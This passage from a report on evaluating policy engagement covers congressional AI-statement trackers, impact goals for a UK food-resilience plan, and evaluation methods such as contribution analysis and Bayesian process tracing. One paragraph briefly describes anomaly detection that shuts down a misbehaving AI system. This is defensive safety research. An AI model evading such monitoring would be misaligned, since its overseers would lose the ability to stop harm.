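Other counts measure politicians' statements, which are closer to policy decisions than citations are. *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) used AI models to assess every member of Congress for about $300. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work), how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on China. On the China scale, 0 meant that the member did not mention the country or did not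 think it relevant, 50 meant that it was one motive among several, and 100 meant that it was the only motive.

Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members of Congress. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, but zroe1 described about a third of them as mainly concerned with beating China. Members in that third would count as a success for a campaign to make Congress notice AGI, but perhaps as a failure for one to make it cautious. zroe1 checked every quotation in the post and a sample of the scores, and judged the scores reasonable but noisy.

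*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), published in November, presents a tracker that gives members of Congress letter grades. An A or a B means a member has made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Forty-two senators in the next Congress and 120 members of the House got one of these grades. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had said that the most advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity", got an A, and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, got a B. The tracker also records members' positions on four safety topics.

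Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly all the senators and changed a few grades, but checked the House less thoroughly. Unchecked errors could distort the House total, because errors don't cancel out when most members belong in one category. Suppose 100 of the 435 House members take the risk seriously, and Claude grades 90% of each group correctly. It will find 90 of the 100 but wrongly include about 34 of the other 335, for a total of 124, which overstates support by about a quarter. Amram could estimate the actual error by checking a random sample of perhaps 60 House members by hand.

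Concern very likely grew after the September alarm that Solender described, but the counts of 20 members in January and 162 in November don't show that it grew eightfold. zroe1 counted members who took AGI seriously, while Amram counted statements about catastrophe, used a different grading scheme and included newly elected members. A fair comparison would apply one scheme to the statements from both months.

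### Labels, votes and vocabulary

Trackers also disagree on whether AI divides the parties. zroe1 found no clear party split over how seriously members took AGI, though most of those who worried most about extinction were Democrats. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes a sharp split, with nearly 70% of the Republicans it classified positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats critical. Newsweek scored all 537 members on votes and bills as well as statements, according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026), and thought members did not divide neatly by party. The parties were far apart on data centres but close on competition with China. These findings are compatible, because a member can like the AI industry and still fear the systems it may build.

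The NOTUS journalist, Anusha Mathur, sorted 256 members by hand and then emailed them all to ask whether they agreed. Anxious Democratic staff complained that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved about a dozen members out of that category. One was Representative Dave Min, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" before his office sent a more balanced statement. These changes may have made the labels fairer, but they may also have replaced what members had said with how their offices wanted them to look. If campaigners start to reward members for favorable labels, members will have a reason to produce quotable statements for the tracker.

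A politician can also express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, as a reader who works in policy pointed out in the comments on *What Washington Says About AGI*. An easy check is to look for actions that take more effort than making a statement. On the day Amram's tracker appeared, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). That is far fewer than the 120 with good grades, although some of the 120 may not have known about the caucus or may join later. Two of the caucus's three chairs, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, had been on zroe1's list in January, which is modest evidence that statements can help predict who will act.

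The crudest method is to count words. In *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025), the Center for AI Policy complained that a 273-page report by a House task force used "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. The Center was campaigning for stricter rules, but anyone can check its count. The count suggests that catastrophic risk was not a priority for the task force, but it can't show that the members ignored the danger, because they may have used other words for it, such as "tail end risk mitigation".

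Officials may also change their vocabulary because they are ordered to. According to Newsweek, President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. A researcher who counts how often the government mentions superintelligence will see a large increase, even if no official has considered machines more capable than people.

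### Using counts well

Counts are useful for following a trend if the method and the list of sources stay the same. Murat and colleagues found that newer documents in Overton are less likely to cite research, but this may be because the index has added more government documents. Suppose 5% of government documents and 30% of think-tank documents cite research. If the index is half government and half think-tank documents, the overall share is 17.5%. If it becomes nine-tenths government documents, the share falls to 7.5%, even though the rate for each type is unchanged. A centre could avoid this problem by searching the documents of the same 20 ministries and agencies every year.

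Comparing a paper's citation count with those of similar papers is usually more informative than the raw total. Szomszor and Adie recommend comparing papers from the same subject and year, and cite advice that each comparison group should contain at least 250 papers. Research on global catastrophic risk has too few papers to form many groups of that size, so a paper on engineered pandemics would have to be compared with public health papers in general. Policy documents cite research that is about ten years old on average, so a low count for a recent paper means little.

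Counts are probably most valuable for finding cases to investigate. If a centre's papers have 42 policy citations, an evaluator can read all 42 passages in a day or two and set aside the documents that the centre's own staff wrote. Most of the rest will be background footnotes, but one might be a ministry's plan that bases a decision on a figure or a list of viruses from a paper. The evaluator can then ask the official who drafted the plan what it would have contained without the paper. A tracker of politicians' statements can also identify people to interview, such as a senator whose grade rises from D to A, especially if the change came before the issue made headlines.

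## Setting impact goals

A citation or a minister's speech is easier to interpret if the research group wrote down beforehand what it wanted to change. A useful goal specifies who should do what differently, by when, and through which decision process. It also defines partial success, because few attempts to change policy succeed completely.

Suppose a British research group wants its government to plan how to feed the country after a disaster that blocks sunlight. A nuclear war, a supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact could put enough material into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests for years.

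### Finding a gap

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, surveyed the treaties, organisations and expert networks that deal with eight hazards, from pandemics to solar geoengineering. For each hazard, they listed what these arrangements cover, what they leave out and what needs attention.

Comparing hazards reveals some gaps that are hard to see otherwise. Astronomers have good arrangements for finding asteroids, and many treaties are meant to prevent nuclear war, but nobody can prevent a super-volcanic eruption. All three could destroy harvests, so one food plan could help with all of them. But preparing for lost harvests falls to general disaster agencies, and Rhodes and Kemp doubt that these could cope. The UN's disaster risk office and its main framework concentrate on much smaller natural disasters.

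The survey also helps to compare how neglected each risk is with how dangerous it is. Rhodes and Kemp report that super-volcanic eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts about once in several hundred thousand, yet the arrangements for managing volcanic risk are much weaker. No global organisation has a mandate to manage it.

However, some gaps exist because powerful governments want them. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons has around 500 staff and inspects facilities, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three and no inspections. Governments tried to negotiate an inspection system for it but failed in the early 2000s. A group that wants to revive the idea should first find out which governments objected and whether they still do.

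The survey dates from 2019, so some of it is out of date. Rhodes and Kemp thought an agreement on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the foreseeable future, but governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's report *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. A group with a national goal also needs national evidence. In December 2025, Sam Hilton found that Britain's public risk register still left out super-volcanic eruptions, and the food group could start with that omission.

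### Wording the goal

The checklist in CSER's 2021 guide contains most of the questions a group needs, but they are scattered among dozens of others. Rios Rojas and colleagues ask researchers to consider their impact goals before they start and look for "leverage points", the places in a policy process where pressure has most effect. They also ask who the main policy audience is and whether the findings will be ready in time for a particular meeting. After the engagement, they ask researchers to check whether they reached their goals and whether the goals were realistic.

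It is better to ask whether a goal is realistic when setting it, because anyone can call a goal unrealistic after missing it. A group can do this by writing down how likely it thinks it is to succeed. The checklist also has no question about what would count as partial success.

| Part of the goal | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The government | The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) |
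| What it does differently | Takes food risks seriously | Adopts and funds a plan to feed everyone in Britain for two years after a severe loss of sunlight |
| By when | Soon | December 2030 |
| Decision process | Not stated | The Cabinet Office adds the scenario to the national risk assessment; the Treasury funds the plan in a spending review |
| Partial success | More awareness | Defra puts an official in charge and writes a plan, but has no budget for it |
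| What doesn't count | Not stated | A debate in Parliament, or a promise that nobody has the job of keeping |
| Forecast | Not stated | About 10% for full success and another 20% for partial success |

Rios Rojas and colleagues strongly recommend testing proposals on former civil servants or government advisers. A former Defra official could say within minutes whether the department has the authority to write such a plan. The checklist also suggests approaching political advisers for short-term advocacy and civil servants for long-term advocacy. Ministers and their advisers may change during the food group's four years, so the group should probably spend more effort on civil servants.

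### Graded signs of progress

The group will want some sign of progress before 2030. Outcome mapping, a planning method that Canada's International Development Research Centre published in 2001, can help with this. A team first names the people or organisations it deals with directly and hopes to influence. For each one, it then lists "progress markers", the changes in behaviour it would expect to see, like to see or love to see.

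| Partner | Expect to see | Like to see | Love to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office risk officials | They attend a briefing and comment on the scenario | They ask for further analysis and share their objections | They add the scenario to the risk assessment and review it regularly |
| Defra food officials | They discuss what they know about food stocks | They put someone in charge and rehearse the scenario | They keep the plan up to date without reminders |
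| Treasury officials | They explain what evidence on costs they need | They compare the plan with other uses of the money | They fund it for several years |

Every marker describes something the partner does, so publishing more briefings does not in itself count as progress. The "expect to see" markers are deliberately easy to reach, and officials may attend a briefing out of politeness. If the group has reached all of these after two years but none of the harder ones, it should change its approach.

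The middle column is probably the most informative, because these actions take some of officials' time or commit them to something. The group should not add the markers up into a score, since three meetings matter less than one budget. It should also record reversals, such as Defra moving the official in charge to another job and not replacing them.

### A theory of change for the food plan

A theory of change explains why one change should lead to another, which progress markers don't do. It is most useful when the group also writes down what would show that each assumption is wrong.

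| Step | Assumption | Sign that the assumption is wrong | What the group does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group estimates how much food Britain could grow and import | The estimates are good enough to plan with | A small change in the amount of smoke reverses the advice | Recommends only measures that help in most scenarios |
| The Cabinet Office adds the scenario to the risk assessment | Officials left it out because nobody had made the case | Officials understand the case and still think the disaster too unlikely | Links the plan to a likelier shock, such as closed shipping routes |
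| Defra writes a plan | Defra accepts that this is its job | Each department refers the group to another | Asks a parliamentary committee to find out who is responsible |
| The Treasury funds it | The plan is cheap enough | The Treasury supports it "in principle" | Proposes a smaller plan without large stockpiles |
| Defra rehearses and updates it | The work survives a change of minister | Two years pass without an exercise | Seeks a legal duty to report to Parliament |
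| After a disaster, fewer people starve | Fuel, transport and public order hold up | An exercise reveals that deliveries would stop | Gives local authorities their own supplies and powers |

The forecast in the goal comes from this chain. Suppose the group estimates a 50% chance that the Cabinet Office adds the scenario, a 60% chance that Defra writes a plan if it does, and a 35% chance that the Treasury funds the plan if Defra writes one. The chance of a funded plan is then 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.35, or about 10%. The chance that Defra writes a plan but gets no money is about 20%.

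These figures are guesses, but they can help the group decide where to work. Raising the Treasury's 35% by ten percentage points would add 3 points to the chance of full success, compared with 2.1 points for the same increase in the Cabinet Office's 50%. If both increases take equal effort, the group should spend more time on costs and less on explaining nuclear winter.

Cost is a serious obstacle for any plan that relies on stockpiles. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) estimated that a year's food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion, at the roughly 70 cents a day that the world's poorest people spend on food. At that price, two years' food for Britain's 69 million people would cost about $35 billion, not including storage. The group would do better to propose a small reserve, rationing, and ways to feed people with crops now fed to animals.

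The plan does have one political advantage over the £1 billion programme in the earlier example, because most of the benefit would go to the country that paid for it.

Rehearsals can test part of the last step, but Rhodes and Kemp point out that the conflict that leads to a nuclear war might also damage the ability to respond.

### X-risk sheets

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) presents an "X-risk sheet", a form on which AI safety researchers similarly explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk (x-risk) from advanced AI. They name the dangers it would reduce directly and the contributing factors it would affect indirectly. They also consider how the work might make things worse, for example by making AI systems more capable in general.

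One of the paper's running examples is anomaly detection, software that identifies unusual behaviour in an AI system. It could reduce risk directly by shutting a system down before it does harm. It could also reduce risk indirectly by making inspections cheaper or by reducing the false alarms that lead operators to ignore warnings.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is a mistake to accept only direct effects. Accidents in complex systems usually have many causes, which may reinforce one another, so an analyst who looks for a single chain of events will miss factors such as competition between companies or a poor safety culture. The same criticism applies to theories of change. For example, a published food plan might lead supermarkets to make their own preparations, which would make the government's plan cheaper and more likely to survive. The food group should write down such effects even though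 they don't fit into the table.

However, almost any paper could claim to improve a safety culture. Authors also fill in the sheets themselves and have an interest in a favourable answer. A policy group that borrows the idea should ask an outsider what evidence would show that the claimed route is wrong.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also use a simple formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

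The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. For a chemical plant, safer chemicals reduce the hazard, a remote site reduces exposure and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. A disarmament treaty would reduce the hazard of nuclear war, whereas the food plan would reduce people's vulnerability to it. Since Rhodes and Kemp found that governance of vulnerabilities is much less developed than governance of hazards, a small group may be able to contribute more by working on vulnerabilities.

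### Few deep engagements or many light ones

Rios Rojas and colleagues suggested two strategies for CSER without choosing between them. One is to give direct advice in fewer policy processes and spend more time learning how a problem is governed and how the politics work, so that CSER could work with the organisations most able to bring about change. The other is to engage with as many processes as possible, to learn from many attempts and spread the chance of success across them.

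Suppose a group has time for either two deep engagements, each with a 15% chance of changing a policy, or 20 light ones, each with a 2% chance.

| | Two deep engagements | Twenty light engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of policies changed | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of changing at least one | 28% | 33% |
| Average benefit, if a change from deep work is worth twice as much | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Light work does slightly better if all the policy changes are equally valuable, and worse if deep work produces more valuable ones. The second row also depends on the attempts succeeding or failing independently. If all 20 proposals need money from the same treasury official, one refusal could stop them all, and the group will have spread its risk much less than it thinks.

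The group may also learn less from light work than CSER hoped. With these figures, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 engagements changes a policy, and 20 failures would not show which approach was best. Progress markers would help because, if six offices ask for more analysis and the other 14 never reply, the group can look for differences between the two sets of offices.

The experiment with Brazilian mayors suggests that light engagement can work when a policy is cheap and one person can approve it. The food plan needs three departments to act in sequence, so a single briefing is unlikely to be enough. The group could begin with short briefings for 12 teams across government, then work closely with the two that respond best. It should consider officials' power as well as their enthusiasm, because the friendliest ones may have no say over the budget.

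### What changes when a policy window opens

The best use of the group's time will also depend on events. Suppose its second goal is a law requiring large food companies to keep emergency reserves. The group believes Parliament would consider this only after a serious food shortage, and puts the chance of one in the next five years at 20%. If a shortage happened, the law would have a 6% chance of passing without the group's work and a 10% chance with it.

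Before a shortage, the work adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a law:

20% × (10% − 6%) = 0.8 points

Once a shortage has happened, the 20% becomes 100%, so the same work adds 4 points and is worth five times as much as before, even though the law is no better.

This can change priorities. A project might add 2 percentage points to the chance of an equally valuable policy whether or not there is a shortage. That project is a better use of time today but a worse one after a shortage. A group that fixed its goals for five years would probably work on the wrong thing for part of that time.

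As Kingdon's theory suggests, the group should still draft the bill before the window opens, since this takes little work, but it could leave the briefings for MPs until there is a shortage. The group should state in the written goal which events would trigger a review and what work would then stop. It should also keep the old version, with the date and the reason for the change, so that nobody can hide a failure by revising the goal.

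The 20% estimate could easily be wrong. If the real chance of a shortage is 5%, early work adds only 0.2 points. The group could ask outside forecasters to estimate the chance, since they have less reason to be hopeful. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments. The crowd's final forecasts were right on 92% of the true-or-false questions in the test set, but people made those forecasts just before each question closed, when they often had much more information than anyone has about the next five years.

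### When to do more research first

Sometimes a group should aim to learn more before it recommends anything. Decision analysts estimate the value of information by comparing the choice someone would make now with the choice they would make if they knew more. They usually express the benefits in money, which is difficult here because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett avoids the problem by comparing how much each option reduces the yearly probability of a catastrophe per dollar. In words, the formula is:

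value of research = (cost of the old best option × new risk reduction ÷ old risk reduction) − cost of the new best option

For example, suppose a government's best option costs £100 million and cuts the yearly risk by two in a million. Researchers then find another option that costs £60 million and cuts the risk by three in a million. At the first option's rate, a reduction of three in a million would have cost £150 million. The government could have spent up to £90 million on the research and still got as much safety for its money. If the research has a 30% chance of finding this option and otherwise changes nothing, it is worth up to £27 million before the result is known.

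Barrett illustrated the method with two ways to reduce risk.

| | Tracking and deflecting asteroids | A year's food for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion, counting only asteroids and comets | 4 in 100 million | 0.2 in 100 million |
| The same, counting nuclear war as well | 4 in 100 million | 10 in 100 million |

If asteroids and comets are the only concern, tracking them is about 20 times as cost-effective as stockpiling food. If nuclear war is also a concern, stockpiling is about two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking. Barrett calculated that perfect information about the risks and remedies would be worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

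Those two dollar figures are much less reliable than the comparison. Barrett describes the model as very simple and assumes that stockpiles could reduce the chance of catastrophe by anything from 10% to 90%. The derivation also treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, but the two are generally not equal. And the formula can give a positive value to research that doesn't change which option is chosen, whereas a standard analysis would give such research no value.

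Even so, the comparison is useful for setting goals. An official responsible only for asteroids would be right to reject the food stockpile, so the food group needs to reach someone responsible for several hazards, such as the Cabinet Office's risk team. The group should also ask which unknowns would change its advice. It need not wait for better estimates of the smoke from a nuclear war if Britain needs a rationing plan under every plausible estimate. If a cheap way of growing food without sunlight would make a large reserve unnecessary, it is worth investigating that method before anyone asks the Treasury for money.

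### Who should choose the goals?

Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend a yearly meeting to set CSER's policy strategy and a board to support research with policy potential. They leave open who should sit on the board. In practice, researchers and the donors who pay them strongly influence which goals the field pursues.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this is dangerous. They are not outsiders: when Cremer and Kemp (2021) published an earlier version, one worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the other at CSER. They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the most influential in the field. It combines three beliefs:

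- Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for people to become something beyond human, for example by greatly extending their lives and minds.
- Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, including by creating more happy people.
- Strong longtermism holds that the effects of some choices on the distant future matter more than their effects today.

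Few people hold all three beliefs, but Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs affect what researchers recommend. Someone who believes that humanity must eventually develop very advanced technology will be reluctant to ban a dangerous invention. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommends research on safe AI instead of a halt to development. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience included similar advice in a report for UK policymakers.

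Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that a measure against a catastrophe will itself do serious harm. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to keep far more secrets from the public and to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority, and cite a study that linked greater use of emergency powers in natural disasters to more deaths. The study controlled for the severity and size of each disaster, but there may be other reasons why some governments both used more powers and lost more people.

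Their concern about donors has some support. Cremer and Kemp calculate that Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, and it had spent $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. The press reports described earlier, on who paid for student AI safety groups and for the 2026 campaigns, also support the concern. A donor can shape a field's goals by funding some proposals and not others, and researchers who expect to need another grant may avoid goals that the donor would dislike. However, none of this evidence shows that a donor dictated a recommendation.

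To guard against these dangers, Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people to work in the field, and ordinary citizens to debate its recommendations in assemblies. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones, and that people who would bear a risk should help decide whether to take it.

Researchers can answer part of this criticism by justifying their goals without any unusual beliefs. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that governments should do much more even if future generations don't matter, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people alive today. It recommends that longtermists campaign for policies that pass the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments already use. This would rule out demands for huge sacrifices now for the distant future. But a cost-benefit analysis still needs a probability of catastrophe, and Cremer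 and Kemp doubt that anyone can estimate one well enough.

Another answer is that researchers only advise, while elected governments decide. Cremer and Kemp reply that the field is deliberately seeking power, and point out that the UN Secretary-General and a British prime minister have referred to its ideas. Elected governments are also an imperfect safeguard. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act as an example of a harmful response, and an elected Congress passed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

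The public may not always be more cautious than experts, either. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons, but in the parallel experiments described earlier, the American public was more willing to use them than military officers and strategists were. An assembly that meets for several weekends might reach a more careful view than survey respondents do. Its conclusions would still depend partly on who chose the speakers and wrote the briefing papers, and researchers who did both could keep much of their influence.

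Since 2021, campaigns against mirror bacteria and superintelligence have weakened the complaint that the field rarely considers stopping a technology. But calling for more bans does not necessarily make the field more representative.

Cremer and Kemp are most persuasive about measures that restrict people's freedom or are hard to undo. It would be excessive to hold a citizens' assembly before asking an official to add a scenario to a risk assessment. An assembly would be much more useful for deciding who should eat first under rationing, because that is a question of values that affects everyone. Citizens have no particular advantage in estimating how much smoke a burning city would produce.

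For most goals, a group could let donors choose the broad subject but not the recommendation. It could also ask people who would bear the costs to comment on a draft. For the food plan, they would include farmers, food banks and people in countries that import grain. Rhodes and Kemp also advise expert groups to be open about who funds them and to plan for the loss of a major funder. A group with a second source of income can more easily choose a goal that its main donor dislikes.

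### Writing harms into the goal

A group can deal with response risk by stating in its goal the harms it wants to avoid, as precisely as it states the benefits. The food plan could do harm in at least four ways.

| Possible harm | Limit written into the goal | What the group does if the government exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain buys grain quickly and raises prices for poorer countries | Defra spreads its purchases over ten years and stops when world prices are high | Asks Defra to suspend purchases |
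| Britain bans food exports in a crisis and others retaliate | The plan includes agreements to keep trading | Opposes the plan until Defra adds them |
| Ministers keep emergency powers after the crisis | Powers to ration or seize food end after three months unless Parliament renews them | Withdraws its support and explains why in public |
| Leaders take greater risks because they think the country could survive a nuclear war | The plan states that many people would still die | Corrects any minister who says otherwise |

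Barrett raises the first problem too and suggests that food stockpiles should be fairly uncontroversial if they don't push up world prices much. The last harm is the hardest to detect, because a leader is unlikely to admit that a food plan made war seem more acceptable. The group can at least avoid encouraging that idea in its own briefings.

The limits matter most during a crisis, when a minister may offer to adopt the plan at once in return for wider powers. A group whose only agreed goal was to get a plan by 2030 would be tempted to accept. Under the limits, a plan that gave ministers a permanent power to seize food would count as a failure, even if the government adopted it early and copied most of the group's draft.

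## Evaluating policy engagement over time

In 2030 anyone will be able to check whether Britain has a funded food plan, but it will be much harder to establish whether the food group contributed to it. Suppose the Cabinet Office adds a loss of sunlight to the national risk assessment in 2028. The group had briefed Cabinet Office officials, but a volcano had also erupted in Indonesia, and the UN's panel on nuclear war had published its report. Evaluators have several methods for cases like this, where they can't run an experiment.

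### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked in Canada's national audit office, designed contribution analysis for programmes that cannot have a control group. He describes six steps in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide for people who run agricultural research. The food group's evaluator would follow them like this:

1. Choose the question. "Did the group cause the decision?" may have no answer, so Mayne would prefer to ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that the group made a difference. The evaluator also lists the other likely influences and decides how much confidence the findings need.
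2. Write out the theory of change, with the assumptions and risks at each step.
3. Gather the existing evidence on whether the expected results occurred, whether the assumptions held and how much the other influences mattered.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" and look for its weak links. There may be plenty of evidence that officials attended the briefing and none that it changed their minds.
5. Look for new evidence on those links, for example by interviewing the official who drafted the new entry.
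6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if it is still weak.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* presents the steps as a loop, which suits a group that works on one policy for years.

The evaluator can claim that the group contributed to the result if the theory is plausible, the group did what it planned, the expected changes followed, and the evaluator has credited other influences for their share. Such a claim means that the group's work was a contributory cause, which *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) defines as a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result.

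This helps with the earlier case in which a university team and a national academy gave ministers the same advice. The team's advice, an accident abroad and a willing minister formed one package sufficient for the law to pass, and the academy's advice formed another with the same accident and minister. Each adviser was necessary within its own package, so both contributed. However, a funder deciding whether to pay for a second adviser still needs to consider the counterfactual, because the law would have passed with only one.

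Mayne also describes three levels of effort. At the least demanding level, evaluators only confirm that the programme delivered its outputs and rely on the theory of change for the rest. That can be enough for vaccinations, because earlier research has established that they produce immunity. The food group needs at least the middle level, where evaluators look for changes among the people the group deals with directly, because nobody has established that briefings produce food plans. At the most demanding level, evaluators follow the effects beyond those people. If a significant contribution is implausible from the start, for example because the group gave one short briefing to a junior official, Mayne would reconsider whether to continue the analysis.

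### Outcome harvesting

Contribution analysis starts from a plan, so it can miss unplanned results. Outcome harvesting, which the evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau developed with colleagues, starts from changes that have already happened and works backwards.

The evaluator first agrees with the people who will use the findings on what they need to know. Next, the evaluator searches the group's records and drafts a short description of each change, covering who did something differently, when, why it matters, and how the group may have contributed. The group's staff correct the drafts and add changes missing from the records. The evaluator then asks knowledgeable people outside the group whether the descriptions are accurate. Finally, the evaluator looks for patterns in the confirmed changes and discusses with the group what to do about them.

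For example, a harvest might find that a supermarket chain started testing how long its warehouses could supply shops without imports after a manager read the group's report. The group had no goal for supermarkets, so an evaluator who only checked its progress markers would have missed this change.

Staff tend to remember successes, so an outcome harvest can easily become another list of achievements. The evaluator should therefore also ask about harmful changes and compare the outcomes with a full list of the group's engagements. Twelve outcomes would be impressive from 15 engagements but might be due to luck if there were 300.

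### Process tracing and its four tests

Both methods can produce a convincing story from evidence that would look much the same if the group had done nothing. Process tracing can check for this. The evaluator works out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then looks for it. The four standard tests, which the political scientist Andrew Bennett explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), differ in what an evaluator can conclude from finding or not finding the evidence.

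| Test | If the evidence is there | If it is missing | Example for the food group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The claim survives but remains unproven | The claim is almost certainly false | Officials had the group's briefing before they drafted the new entry |
| Smoking gun | The claim is very probably true | The claim is a little weaker | The entry repeats a rounding mistake from the group's paper |
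| Doubly decisive | The claim is true and its rivals are false | The claim is false | A complete set of drafts and emails gives the source of every change |
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker | An official calls the briefing useful |

BetterEvaluation warns that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. Evaluators usually have to combine several hoop tests with a smoking gun, if they can find one.

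Hoop tests take little work, because many need only dates. For example, dates alone rule out the claim that Partha Dasgupta gave the Pope the subject of his letter on the environment.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends working out which traces to expect before testing for them. Otherwise, someone who finds a matching sentence can easily decide afterwards that it was the crucial test.

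### A worked example

The tests have no sharp boundaries, so some evaluators use probabilities instead. They apply Bayes' rule, a formula for changing a probability given new evidence. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a paper shaped a bill at 30%, then finds a distinctive clause from the paper in the bill. The evaluator estimates that such a clause would appear in 60% of the bills that the paper had shaped and 5% of those it hadn't.

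Imagine 1,000 bills like this one. The paper shaped 300 of them, and 180 of those contain the clause. It did not shape the other 700, but 35 of those contain the clause anyway. That makes 215 bills with the clause, and the paper shaped 180 of them, or about 84%:

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.84

Now suppose the evaluator has only a friendly testimonial from the bill's sponsor. Politicians like to thank people who have helped them, so the evaluator expects a testimonial in 90% of cases where the paper shaped the bill and in 60% of cases where it didn't. By the same calculation, the probability that the paper shaped the bill rises from 30% to only about 39%.

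| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the paper shaped the bill | Chance if it didn't | New probability if found | New probability if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive clause | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |
| Friendly testimonial | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is when the claim is true than when it is false. The clause is twelve times as likely, but the testimonial is only one and a half times as likely. In the last column, a sponsor's refusal to give a testimonial reduces the probability from 30% to 10%, so a refusal is stronger evidence than praise. Refusals never reach the REF, because universities submit only the testimonials they get.

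Together, the clause and the testimonial raise the probability to about 89% if they are independent. If the sponsor praised the paper only because the evaluator had pointed out the matching clause, the testimonial adds no further evidence.

The 5% is the most important estimate. If other groups had proposed similar wording, the clause might appear in 20% of the bills that the paper did not shape, and finding it would raise the probability that the paper shaped this bill to only 56%. So before relying on a match, an evaluator should search older bills, foreign laws and other groups' papers for the same clause. For Lord Bird's bill, this search leads to the Welsh Act.

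All these percentages are judgements, so a group that wants a high answer can choose numbers that produce one. An outsider should therefore set them before anyone looks for the evidence. The main advantage of using percentages is that critics can dispute a particular number instead of the whole story. However, the result does not measure the size of the contribution. An 84% chance that the paper shaped the bill could mean an 84% chance that it supplied one minor clause.

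*Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applied this approach to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) used it to examine claims about policy impact in Uganda, and IIED's *Clearing the fog* (2020) reports that it made the institute's degree of confidence transparent and replicable. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016), Befani and Mayne tried the two methods together on a teaching programme for girls and judged the combination better than either method alone. These favourable reports come from people who developed or chose the methods, and they show that the approach is workable but not that it gives correct answers.

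### Most engagement goes unevaluated

Few organisations use these methods, or at least few publish the results. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found 513 organisations, mostly in the UK, that try to bring researchers and policymakers together. They had 1,923 activities between them, but only 57 of the organisations had a public evaluation.

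They sorted the activities into nine overlapping types. Some activities count more than once, so the total is 2,321, of which 141 (6%) had been evaluated. The rate was highest for courses that teach decision-makers to use research (28 of 252). It was lower for publicising research, the most common activity (26 of 503), and none of the 58 prizes and rewards for impact had been evaluated.

The evaluations were often weak, too. Many were end-of-project summaries by people who had worked on the project, and they typically reported that participants valued an event or a newsletter. Oliver and colleagues found no robust evaluation that convincingly showed an effect on decision-makers' use of evidence. Government Science and Engineering's *What works to promote academic-policy engagement* (2022) describes an "almost total lack" of evidence about what works. That is slightly too strong, since the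 trials with Brazilian mayors and congressional offices, both published in 2021, did find effects. Oliver and colleagues finished their search in December 2020, before either trial was published, and they could not see evaluations that organisations did not share.

They blame the shortage largely on vague aims. Nobody can say whether a newsletter has succeeded if its purpose is "policy change", but an evaluator could easily check whether officials read it and asked for a meeting. They also point out that useless engagement can do harm, because policymakers have little time and one bad experience may make them less willing to see the next academic. This is a particular danger for research on global catastrophic risk, where a few officials are responsible for the subject and a handful of centres want to meet them. UPEN's *What works when it comes to policy engagement* responds to the review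 by calling for more "science on the science of effective policy advice".

### MacArthur's nuclear programme

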